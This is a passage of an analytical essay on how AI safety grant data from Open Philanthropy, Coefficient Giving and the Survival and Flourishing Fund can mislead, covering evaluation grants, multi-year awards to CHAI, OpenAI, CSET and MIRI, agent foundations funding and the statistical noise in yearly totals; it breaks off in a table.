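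Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, later wrote that its technical team made $40 million of grants in 2024 (*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, 2025). If evaluations still received only the $19 million that Barnes had found, everything else received $21 million, which is 66% less than in 2022 and 52% less than in 2023. These percentages are rough because the team's grants may not match Barnes's category exactly. But delay accounts for only part of the fall, and Nadeau never claimed otherwise.

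### A changed view, one call or too few staff

Open Philanthropy clearly valued evaluations, since it set aside $25 million for them. Barnes's numbers may also suggest that it had come to value other technical research less, but there is little evidence for this. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen placed evaluations under "visibility" and wrote that society also needs safeguards to reduce the risks that evaluations reveal. Those safeguards include interpretability and control protocols (ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do). Their essay is weaker evidence about what the funder thought in 2024, because they wrote it after the pattern had drawn criticism.

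The timing of the benchmark call explains the rise in evaluation grants well enough. The call opened in November and closed the following July, so nearly all its grants were made in one calendar year, including those that pay for two years of work. The timing alone doesn't explain why the dollar total of other grants fell, because money for benchmarks doesn't have to come out of money for interpretability.

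A staff shortage could connect the two. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research, and had held off on open calls because they would have drawn too many applications to handle. Cotra then led the benchmark call, which left less time for other work. Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical team, later agreed with a critic that a lack of capacity to investigate grants had held back the funder's technical grantmaking for a year or two.

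A weakness of the staffing explanation is that Open Philanthropy also had very few technical grantmakers in 2023, when it gave four times as much to work other than evaluations (43.4 ÷ 10.8) as Barnes projected for 2024. One possible reason is that a large renewal takes less work per dollar than a batch of new academic projects, and Cotra had spent much of 2023 on renewals and existing commitments. A dip could then follow several multi-year renewals, but testing that would require the length of each grant. The drop from 2022 to 2023 was also part of a wider change in funding that year, and the benchmark call came too late to have caused it.

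Favaloro also said that when the funder looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready for funding. Mendel's experience suggests that a shortage of good projects is hard to separate from a shortage of grantmakers. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt a far more ambitious project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as specified. A grantmaker without the time or expertise for those conversations might have approved only the $10,000 or turned Gross down.

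A log of the proposals Open Philanthropy received in 2024, with the reason for each decision, would best separate these explanations, but no such log is public. If the funder rejected strong interpretability proposals after proper review, its view had changed. If those proposals went unread, or staff discouraged people from applying, the problem was capacity. Outsiders can see what the funder did after the benchmark call ended and more staff arrived. A lasting preference for evaluations would have kept other technical grants low. If the problem was staffing, those grants should have recovered, especially in subjects the new staff knew.

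### The record in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research offered roughly $40 million over five months, almost four times what Barnes had projected for all non-evaluation work in 2024. It covered 21 research areas, seven of them grouped under "model transparency", which is largely interpretability. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites. Four were in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to break another team's safety measures, and only one was in model transparency. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual research and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

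According to the call, its research areas are biased towards subjects that the evaluators already know, and the funder did not present them as objectively the most important. Mendel knew interpretability and theory, and helped write those parts of the call. A colleague commenting on Mendel's post wrote that Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and less valuable grants in both areas without that knowledge. The technical team tripled in size within a year, and Mendel expected its grants to rise from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

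Mendel and the colleague were both trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress how much one more person matters. The growth in grants is harder to dismiss, but it came in the same year as a new call, so staff numbers were not the only change. A funder's view also depends partly on who works there. A critic commenting on the same post argued that some harder alignment problems lacked grants because few grantmakers understood them.

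Open Philanthropy also remained interested in evaluations. In its separate 2025 call for better capability evaluations, it argued that existing tests were too easy and too poorly understood for how governments and companies expected to use them. After that call closed in April, the funder directed further evaluation proposals to its general call for AI governance and policy. A count that excludes policy grants could miss evaluation grants made through the general call, even though the research is the same.

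The coding below applies Barnes's method to 29 technical grants from the first half of 2025, drawn from the lists of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It uses names alone and excludes policy groups.

| Period | Grants | Technical total | For evaluations, by name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 15 | $12,964,818 | $805,548 | 6% |
| May 2025 | 4 | $5,921,742 | $0 | 0% |
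| June 2025 | 10 | $18,051,890 | $16,255,545 | 90% |
| Together | 29 | $36,938,450 | $17,061,093 | 46% |

The largest grant, $10,943,400, went to OpenMined, a nonprofit, for secure enclaves (protected computing environments) in which outsiders could evaluate language models. Treating it as security research lowers evaluations' overall share from 46% to 17%. Adding three borderline grants, including Epoch AI's general support, raises it to 60%. The funder lists 184 AI grants for 2025, including policy grants. The 29 counted here are not a random sample of them, so they cannot establish what share evaluations received that year.

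The collapse in other technical grants did not last. Even if every borderline case is counted as an evaluation, $14.6 million went to other technical work, more than the $10.8 million Barnes projected for all of 2024. Several of the new grants closely match areas in the 2025 call for proposals. One example is a University of Maryland study of encoded reasoning, the concern that a model's written reasoning may carry hidden meaning. The recovery therefore came partly from a call for proposals, as the rise in evaluations had.

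Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building were on course to rise from $351 million in 2025 to more than $1 billion in 2026. Grant counts suggest a steep decline instead. The list had only 46 grants for 2026 by the summer, and doubling that to estimate the full year gives 92, half the number for 2025. Likely reasons for the mismatch are delays in listing grants and the size of the grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that the funder has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

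The largest awards the funder describes went mainly to work other than evaluations. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Epoch's funding also covers data and economic research, so evaluations account for at most 23% of the total for the three (68 ÷ 298). The funder chose these examples, and a full count could give a different share.

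The funder renamed the focus area in October 2025, so anyone attempting that count will have to change the filter. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives the new name as "Navigating Transformative AI". Someone who searched for the old name and found no grants could wrongly conclude that funding had stopped.

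## Large multi-year grants: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

A funder that commits several years of money at once usually lists the whole amount under the year of the award. Its recorded spending then rises and falls from year to year even if the recipient gets the same amount every year. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group that studies how machines can learn what people want, are an example. The person who compiled the funders' data cites one of them to explain why Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much.

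### The same money counted two ways

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Its director, Stuart Russell, expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and, with enough funding, eventually about $7 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Russell would not have announced such a centre without substantial new money, and a long commitment would make recruiting easier.

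Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a larger renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021, again over five years. Open Philanthropy expected the increase to let the centre expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a supplement of $200,000 over two years, from November 2019.

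An annualised amount is a multi-year grant divided evenly over the years it covers, counted here from the award year. The founding grant comes to $1,111,110 a year ($5,555,550 ÷ 5), the supplement to $100,000 and the renewal to $2,391,049 ($11,955,246 ÷ 5).

| Year | By award year | Annualised |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5,555,550 | $1,111,110 |
| 2017 and 2018, each | $0 | $1,111,110 |
| 2019 | $200,000 | $1,211,110 |
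| 2020 | $0 | $1,211,110 |
| 2021 | $11,955,246 | $2,391,049 |
| 2022 to 2025, each | $0 | $2,391,049 |

The centre's funding peaks in 2021 and then falls to zero for four years when each grant is counted in the year it was awarded. When each grant is spread evenly over the years it covers, funding roughly doubles in 2021 and stays level until 2025. The doubling is probably real, but the collapse is an artefact of counting by award year.

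The centre's output and recruitment showed no sign that it had lost its main funder. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counts 32 papers by the centre's students between May 2022 and April 2023. The centre also added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliated faculty members.

Annualised grants from one funder don't show the centre's total income. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $17.1 million by June 2022, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and EA Funds a little over $120,000. Open Philanthropy's share of these grants is 95% (17.1 ÷ 18.0), but the total leaves out other sources. In 2016, for example, Russell had about $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British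 foundation.

The choice of starting month can also create a false trend. A five-year grant starting in August 2016 ends in July 2021, seven months into the renewal. Spreading the grants by month gives $3.12 million for 2021 (7 × $92,593 + 10 × $8,333 + $2,391,049) and $2.39 million for 2022. The 23% fall comes entirely from the overlap between old grants and new ones in 2021.

Annualising a grant also applies its original topic label to every year it covers. In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected the centre's research to include inferring people's values from text and video, and handling goals that contain vague terms such as "health". By 2023 the centre was also studying recommender systems, cooperation among several agents, and attacks on AI systems, including a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs. Coding the whole $2.39 million a year as research on learning human values would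 therefore overstate that agenda's funding. Open Philanthropy also said it wanted an academic centre to draw researchers into AI safety in general, so even the doubling is rather weak evidence that it preferred this agenda to others.

### Money that went through another charity

Some of the centre's support went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that works with university research groups. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 in January 2019 to hire machine-learning engineers for its work with the centre. In November 2019 it added $705,000 over two years. Good Ventures lists another $1,126,160, apparently from February 2022, for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. A later grant of $1,050,000 paid for interns.

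These four grants total $3,131,160, or 15% of the $20.84 million that the centre received from Open Philanthropy by either route (3.13 ÷ (17.71 + 3.13)). The true share is higher, because Open Philanthropy also funded BERI's collaboration with the centre in July 2017.

Including BERI reduces the 2021 increase from 97% to 53%. Half of the $705,000 belongs to 2020, which raises that year's total from $1,211,110 to $1,563,610. The 53% is approximate, because part of the $705,000 paid for one year of work and the rest for two.

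Filtering by the name of the university causes the opposite error. Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley $2,587,634 over three years for computing at Jacob Steinhardt's lab. A reader who counted every Berkeley grant as support for CHAI would include that money by mistake.

### What happened as the five years ended

The five-year renewal ended in January 2026. No third five-year grant to the centre appears to be public as of December 2026, but the funder lists grants after a delay, so this is weak evidence that the funding stopped. The centre was still active, and its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 people.

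The annualised series therefore drops from $2.39 million in 2025 to zero in 2026. If the funder later lists a renewal dated 2026, the drop will disappear.

Open Philanthropy did add money late in the five years, by changing old rows. It updated the amount of the 2021 renewal in April 2024. The EA Forum's total for June 2022 implies an original amount of about $11.3 million to $11.4 million (17.1 to 17.2, minus 5.56 and 0.20), so the update probably added $0.5 million to $0.6 million. The internship grant grew proportionally more, from an original $500,000 over two years in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* to $1,050,000 in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, after an update in May 2025. A chart by award year shows both increases in the years of the original grants, so a reader looking for signs of continued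 interest in 2024 and 2025 would miss them.

Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to Anca Dragan's lab, which studies how AI agents can work with people and support them. Dragan was a founding investigator at the centre. Coding grants by team would exclude the gift from CHAI's total, though someone coding by agenda might reasonably include it. The gift may indicate that the funder was moving from the centre to individual labs, but one gift is not enough to establish that.

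### OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Two other recipients show how a single award can dominate the list. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to benefit mainly from the partnership, which it valued above support for any particular line of research. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to encourage alignment research there, but most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, so coding all $30 million as alignment would be hard to justify.

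In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET advises policymakers and the grant isn't for alignment research, but Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists it under the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38,920,000 over three years.

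The table below adds up these grants and the three that went directly to CHAI, in millions of dollars. It omits the money for BERI and a smaller award to CSET in January 2021.

| Year | All three recipients | Without OpenAI | Without CSET | All three, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 1.11 |
| 2017 | 30.00 | 0 | 30.00 | 11.11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.11 |
| 2019 | 55.20 | 55.20 | 0.20 | 22.21 |
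| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.21 |
| 2021 | 50.88 | 50.88 | 11.96 | 26.36 |
| 2022 and 2023, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.36 |
| 2024 and 2025, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.39 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the total for all three rises by 84% (55.20 ÷ 30.00). Without CSET it falls by 99% (0.20 ÷ 30.00). The direction of the trend depends on whether a policy grant counts, which is a coding decision rather than a statistical one.

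By the compiler's figures, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, in grants averaging $1.67 million, which implies about 201 grants. If that total covers the whole focus area, the OpenAI grant and the two CSET grants are about 1.5% of the grants and 37% of the money (123.92 ÷ 336). Excluding the OpenAI grant alone lowers the total to $306 million, and excluding the CSET grants alone lowers it to $242 million. A policy grant as large as CSET's also lowers every research agenda's share of the AI total, just as new causes can lower AI's share at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

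Annualising works less well for CSET than for CHAI. Spreading the two CSET grants over their stated terms gives about $24 million a year from 2021 to 2023 (55 ÷ 5 + 38.92 ÷ 3) and nothing from 2024. But CSET announced that the increase in its funding would bring its total for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Spreading the two grants over those seven years gives $13.4 million a year (93.92 ÷ 7), with no drop in 2024.

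The problem is just as serious for recent awards. Coefficient Giving describes $68 million in funding for Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Three times that amount is $68,196,288, so Epoch may be listing one year of a three-year commitment. If so, the 2026 totals from the two sources would differ by a factor of three.

### How much a yearly total varies by chance

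Even if a funder's priorities never changed, its yearly totals would vary, because it would make more grants in some years than in others and because some grants are much larger than the rest. A simple model shows how much variation to expect. Let n be the expected number of grants in a year, and let c be the standard deviation of grant size divided by the mean grant size. If grants arrive at random, then:

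relative spread of the yearly total = √((1 + c²) ÷ n)

The relative spread is the standard deviation of the yearly total divided by its mean. The formula follows from treating the number of grants as a Poisson variable, the standard model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. The variance of the number of grants then equals its mean, n. If grant sizes have mean m and standard deviation s, the yearly total has mean nm and variance n(m² + s²). Taking the square root of this variance and dividing by nm gives the formula, with c = s ÷ m.

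With n = 20 and c = 2.5, the relative spread is √(7.25 ÷ 20) = 0.60, or 60%. A total 40% below expectation is only two-thirds of a standard deviation low, so the shortfall may be due to chance. If all 20 grants were the same size, c would be zero and the spread would be 22%, so most of the noise comes from unequal sizes. A comparison of two years is noisier because chance affects both totals. The standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 60%, or 85% of one year's expected total.

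A value of 2.5 for c is, if anything, low for Open Philanthropy. The OpenAI grant and the two CSET grants alone imply that c is at least 2.9. Their squares add up to 5,440 (55² + 38.92² + 30², in millions of dollars), or 27.1 for each of the 201 grants. Dividing by the square of the mean (1.67² = 2.79) gives a minimum of 9.7 for 1 + c², and including the other grants can only raise it. At 25 to 29 grants a year, roughly the average for the period, the spread is again about 60% (√(9.7 ÷ 25) = 0.62 and √(9.7 ÷ 29) = 0.58).

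The formula rests on three assumptions, none of them quite true: that grants arrive independently and at a constant rate, that their sizes come from one unchanging distribution, and that a grant's size is unrelated to how many others the funder makes. A request for proposals produces many grants at once, as the benchmark call did in 2024, which makes totals vary more. A fixed budget makes totals vary less, because one very large grant leaves less for others, although topic shares may then swing more. Renewals often follow a schedule, so anyone who knew the term of CHAI's founding grant could have predicted a large award around 2021.

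Estimating c is also difficult because c depends heavily on the largest grants. Nineteen grants of $1 million and one of $55 million have a c of 3.2, but without the $55 million grant c is zero. The funder will therefore look much steadier than it is in a period that happens to contain no very large award.

Despite these weaknesses, the formula is a useful check on claims about small groups of grants. With c = 2.5, a funder would have to make about 360 grants a year (8 × 7.25 ÷ 0.4²) for a 40% gap between two years to be at least twice the standard deviation of the difference. Coefficient Giving lists 184 AI grants for 2025, and any one research agenda accounts for only some of them.

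### Ways to reduce the noise

Annualising is the best way to measure how much money a group had to work with, but it is a poor guide to the funder's current views. In the table above, the annualised total for 2022 and 2023 is $26.36 million a year, and it would have been the same if Open Philanthropy had lost all interest in the three recipients at the end of 2021. Annualising also requires knowing the length of each grant, which readers had to find in the summaries that Open Philanthropy stopped writing in mid-2025.

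Counting grants avoids the problem of size, and the relative spread of a count with n = 20 is only 22%. But the number of grants depends partly on paperwork. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made three grants for CHAI's work, worth $1,155,000 in total (250,000 + 200,000 + 705,000), two of them in the same month through different recipients. In 2021 it made one grant worth ten times that total, which a count would record as a two-thirds fall in support.

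The median grant is also resistant to outliers. By the compiler's figures, it was about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, less than a sixth of the mean, and it would be the same if CSET had received $5 million instead of $55 million. The median shows applicants how large a typical grant is, but it cannot show where most of the money went. It can even fall as an agenda's funding grows, if the funder adds many small grants to a few large ones.

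Leaving out the largest grant works better as a test of a trend than as an estimate of it. If the trend changes direction without that grant, as it also does for agent foundations, it depends on one decision. The test has to leave out the largest grant in every year, because doing so only in a year that looks odd would let the reader choose the result. For CHAI, the test removes the 2021 renewal, the funder's most important decision about the centre in those years. Large grants often get the most scrutiny, so leaving them out can discard the best evidence of what a funder believes.

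Moving averages can be calculated without knowing how long each grant lasts, but they require a choice of window. A three-year average of CHAI's direct grants, using each year and the two before it, is about $4 million from 2021 to 2023 and zero in 2024, so it only delays the false collapse. A five-year average comes close to the annualised figures, but only because the window matches the length of the two main grants. The same window would spread OpenAI's three-year grant over five years. A real end to funding would also take five years to appear in full, and because neighbouring years share most of their data, a single large grant can look like a sustained trend.

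Readers can also compare each renewal with the grant before it. Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's main grant at 2.15 times the earlier annual rate (2,391,049 ÷ 1,111,110), which is good evidence that it was satisfied with the centre in January 2021. This comparison excludes new groups and groups that never got a second grant, and it can't show whether the funder changed its mind during the following five years.

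## Agent foundations: one funder stops while others pay

Comparing each renewal with the previous grant works only while the renewals continue. Open Philanthropy's annual support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rose with every general-support grant from 2016 to 2020, and no later one appears to be public. Because MIRI was the best-known group in agent foundations, someone who read only Open Philanthropy's list would probably conclude that the funder had dropped the topic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, by contrast, shows very little for agent foundations between 2021 and 2024, then more than $1.6 million a year.

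### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

| Award | Amount | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

These four grants total $14,606,250. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* lists another $150,000 grant, from June 2018, to help programmers move into AI safety.

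Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research unusually closely. It asked for MIRI's best recent work and received five results, all in agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work between them, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

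Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

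Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave it $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment and expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right values, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The funder thought it could have justified any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude to MIRI as a whole. So the grant is a poor measure of what the funder thought agent foundations was worth, even though it followed a detailed review of that agenda. MIRI (2016) also planned to spend some of the money on machine learning research.

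Open Philanthropy's annual funding for MIRI rose to two and a half times its previous level in 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' views.

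A committee set the next two amounts by combining its members' judgments. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It repeated this in 2020, when the annual rate nearly tripled. The rate therefore rose to 7.7 times its starting level in four years (3,851,875 ÷ 500,000), although the funder described only one clear improvement in its opinion of the research. This suggests that support could also end without the funder thinking any worse of the research.

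The 2020 grant also has two published amounts. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. MIRI (2020) attributed that difference to Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then a partner of Open Philanthropy. The partnership fell through and other donors supplied the money. Anyone using Good Ventures' database to measure Open Philanthropy's support would miss 19% of the grant (1.46 ÷ 7.70).

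### Why the grants may have ended

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a reason for not renewing its support after 2020. In 2016 it warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but it renewed in 2019 and 2020 without describing one. Progress in deep learning may also have lowered its opinion of the agenda, given what its advisers had said about AI arriving within 20 years, though this is a guess.

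MIRI (2025) reports that donations in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser. It also reports that technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022, which is roughly when the two-year grant would have run out. By then MIRI needed the money less and was leaving the topic, so even a funder that admired agent foundations would have had a good reason not to renew.

A search for MIRI's name may turn up one later award for a different project. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 in November 2020 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project that receives its money through MIRI.

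### What the donors said in 2024

Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced in 2024 that they were leaving some areas. *An update from Good Ventures* stated that their foundation would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It did not name the sub-causes. The foundation would also no longer expand into new causes by default. Open Philanthropy's follow-up gave one example of a potential new area the foundation would not fund, research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy added that the foundation planned to keep all its broad focus areas in the near term.

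Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments, mostly in reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Moskovitz's reasons were mainly about his own limits. Each area took energy and attention and could bring stress or a loss of political influence. He found this harder to accept in areas where he lacked conviction, and gave insect welfare as an example. He also felt responsible for what grantees did but couldn't know them all, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default.

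Habryka thought this amounted to a blacklist of the rationality community, a network of people around LessWrong interested in reasoning and AI risk. Moskovitz replied that broad cuts had been necessary. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it seemed likely to do good on balance. Habryka named MIRI and research on decision theory among the things Open Philanthropy had supported well.

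None of Moskovitz's reasons concerned the results of agent foundations research. The announcement came four years after the last general-support grant to MIRI, so it is unlikely to explain why those grants ended. It could explain why Open Philanthropy didn't return to the topic, because many agent foundations researchers have ties to the rationality community. A strong proposal from one of them might have been rejected in 2024 for reasons unrelated to its mathematics.

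Even this effect may have been partial or temporary. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research accepted conceptual proposals but set a high bar for them. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and some smaller areas it had avoided.

### Why grants to MIRI no longer track the topic

MIRI now tries mainly to persuade the public and governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Its projected 2026 budget was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of its governance work, and MIRI describes its remaining technical alignment research as "a small amount". If MIRI spends a general-support grant in the same proportions, less than 28% of it pays for technical alignment research of any kind (2.3 ÷ 8.1).

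The Survival and Flourishing Fund's award to MIRI rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1,607,000 in 2025. A coder who still treated MIRI as an agent foundations group would record a thirtyfold increase in funding for the topic. Based on the budget shares above, less than $456,000 of the 2025 award would have gone to technical research (0.284 × 1,607,000), and perhaps almost none.

MIRI's finances better explain part of the increase. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had just over two years of reserves and didn't urgently need funds. A year later it expected to fall $6 million short of its two-year target. The 2025 award was also a matching pledge, an option that raised an applicant's evaluation. MIRI later collected the full match after raising $1,802,437 from individual donors, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). For this award, at least,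 the listed amount is close to the amount paid.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes $1,561,000 of the 2025 award, or 97%, to the three-person Freedom Track and $46,000 to the six-person Main Track. The Main Track included Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president. If they had to abstain from judging MIRI, that could have reduced the Main Track's contribution. The fund's announcement of the results does not mention such a rule or whether either of them abstained.

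The split could have arisen without a conflict of interest, because the two tracks evidently disagreed about several groups. The Freedom Track also supplied almost all the money for the fellowship programme PIBBSS, and it gave $689,000 to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, compared with $17,000 from the Main Track. Abstentions by Bourgon and Soares would have tended to lower MIRI's total, so they can't explain its rise since 2024.

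Readers might instead worry that the two leaders steered money to MIRI. The Main Track's small contribution is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive. Recommenders discuss their estimates across the round and can influence one another, and the fund doesn't publish each person's figures.

### Counting the groups that do the research

A better method is to leave out MIRI's general support and count the groups that work mainly on agent foundations. The topics below are based on each group's known work, since the fund's purpose column rarely lists a topic.

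| Group | Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Mathematics of reasoning and concepts | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| Dovetail | What makes a system an agent | $0 | $0 | $1,019,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | Agent foundations in general | $0 | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| James Payor | Logic and formal verification | $0 | $202,000 | $207,000 |
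| John Wentworth | Concepts that different minds would share | $0 | $258,000 | $0 |
| David Lorell | Same topic, with Wentworth | $0 | $230,000 | $0 |
| CORAL | Mathematical theory of learning agents | $0 | $140,000 | $0 |
| Total | | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |

AFFINE's 2025 figure combines two projects ($79,000 + $165,000). Payor is the most doubtful inclusion, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the purpose of the 2026 award as "Formal Verification Foundations Research". Leaving Payor out of both years changes the rise only from 16% (1,929 ÷ 1,667) to 18% (1,722 ÷ 1,465).

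The Dovetail award matters far more, because it determines whether funding rose or fell. Without its $1,019,000, the 2026 total is $910,000, and the 16% rise becomes a 45% fall (910 ÷ 1,667). This is a harsh test, though, because it leaves the largest 2025 grant in place. Excluding that grant too, which went to the Eisenstat programme, still gives a 15% fall (910 ÷ 1,074).

The rise also disappears when the money is measured as a share of the total. The narrow list received 4.9% of the fund's recommendations in 2025 ($1.667 million of $34.33 million) and 3.1% of the main round in 2026 ($1.929 million of $63.1 million, the sum of the round's rows).

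A single award cannot explain the earlier jump, from $103,000 to $1,667,000. Without the Eisenstat programme in either year, funding still rose from nothing to $1,074,000. But some of the jump may be due to a change of judges. Soares, who joined the panel in 2025, co-wrote two of the papers that Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016, and may well have valued this kind of work more than other recommenders did.

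The $1,667,000 came from three sources, not only Soares's track. The Main Track supplied $634,000 (38%), the Freedom Track $691,000 (41%) and the simulated average recommender $342,000 (21%), compared with the simulated recommender's share of about 10% of the whole round ($3.58 million of $34.33 million). So agent foundations groups had unusually broad support in the year when MIRI depended almost entirely on one track.

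Three of the six recipients from 2025, Wentworth, Lorell and CORAL, have no row in 2026. The fund's table lists only awards, so they may have applied and been rejected, found money elsewhere or not applied. Only a rejection would be evidence about the fund's opinion of them.

### A broader list

Some groups do related theoretical work but don't clearly belong to agent foundations. The Prague group studies how many AI systems and people interact. PIBBSS supports researchers who draw on fields such as biology and economics to understand intelligence. The Topos Institute works mainly on category theory, a branch of mathematics. The broader list below adds these three groups, as well as the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The 2024 ARC award went to the organisation that kept the theory team.

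| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow list | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,580,000 |
| PIBBSS | $0 | $1,014,000 | $564,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 | $643,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $85,000 | $126,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $837,000 | $3,692,000 | $4,842,000 |

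The broader total rises by 31% from 2025 to 2026 (4,842 ÷ 3,692). Without Dovetail, it rises by only 4% (3,823 ÷ 3,692). Its share of the round falls from 10.8% to 7.7%, so the dollars and the share again move in opposite directions.

The broader list, unlike the narrow one, includes matching pledges of $1,320,000 in 2025 and $1,128,000 in 2026. If none of them were paid, the totals would be $2,372,000 and $3,714,000, a rise of 57%. The 2024 total is less reliable because it covers only the main round. The fund's Initiative Committee gave the Topos Institute another $400,000 that year, mostly to develop the CatColab software. If that grant were included, the 2025 total would be 3.0 times the 2024 total ($3,692,000 ÷ $1,237,000) instead of 4.4 times.

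The trend in a broad list depends heavily on which grantees the coder includes. Simplex, which uses mathematics to study the internal structure that neural networks learn, received $74,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $647,000 in 2026. It probably belongs under interpretability, but counting it as agent foundations theory would make the rise from 2025 to 2026 49% (5,489 ÷ 3,692) instead of 31%. The narrow list has clearer boundaries but is so small that Dovetail alone can reverse its trend.

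### Moskovitz's money in the 2026 round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund called for applications to its 2026 round, it named Jaan Tallinn as the only funder. The list of results names Moskovitz beside Tallinn on more than half of the awards. Moskovitz supplied $1,799,000 of the $1,929,000 for the narrow list, or 93%:

| Group | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
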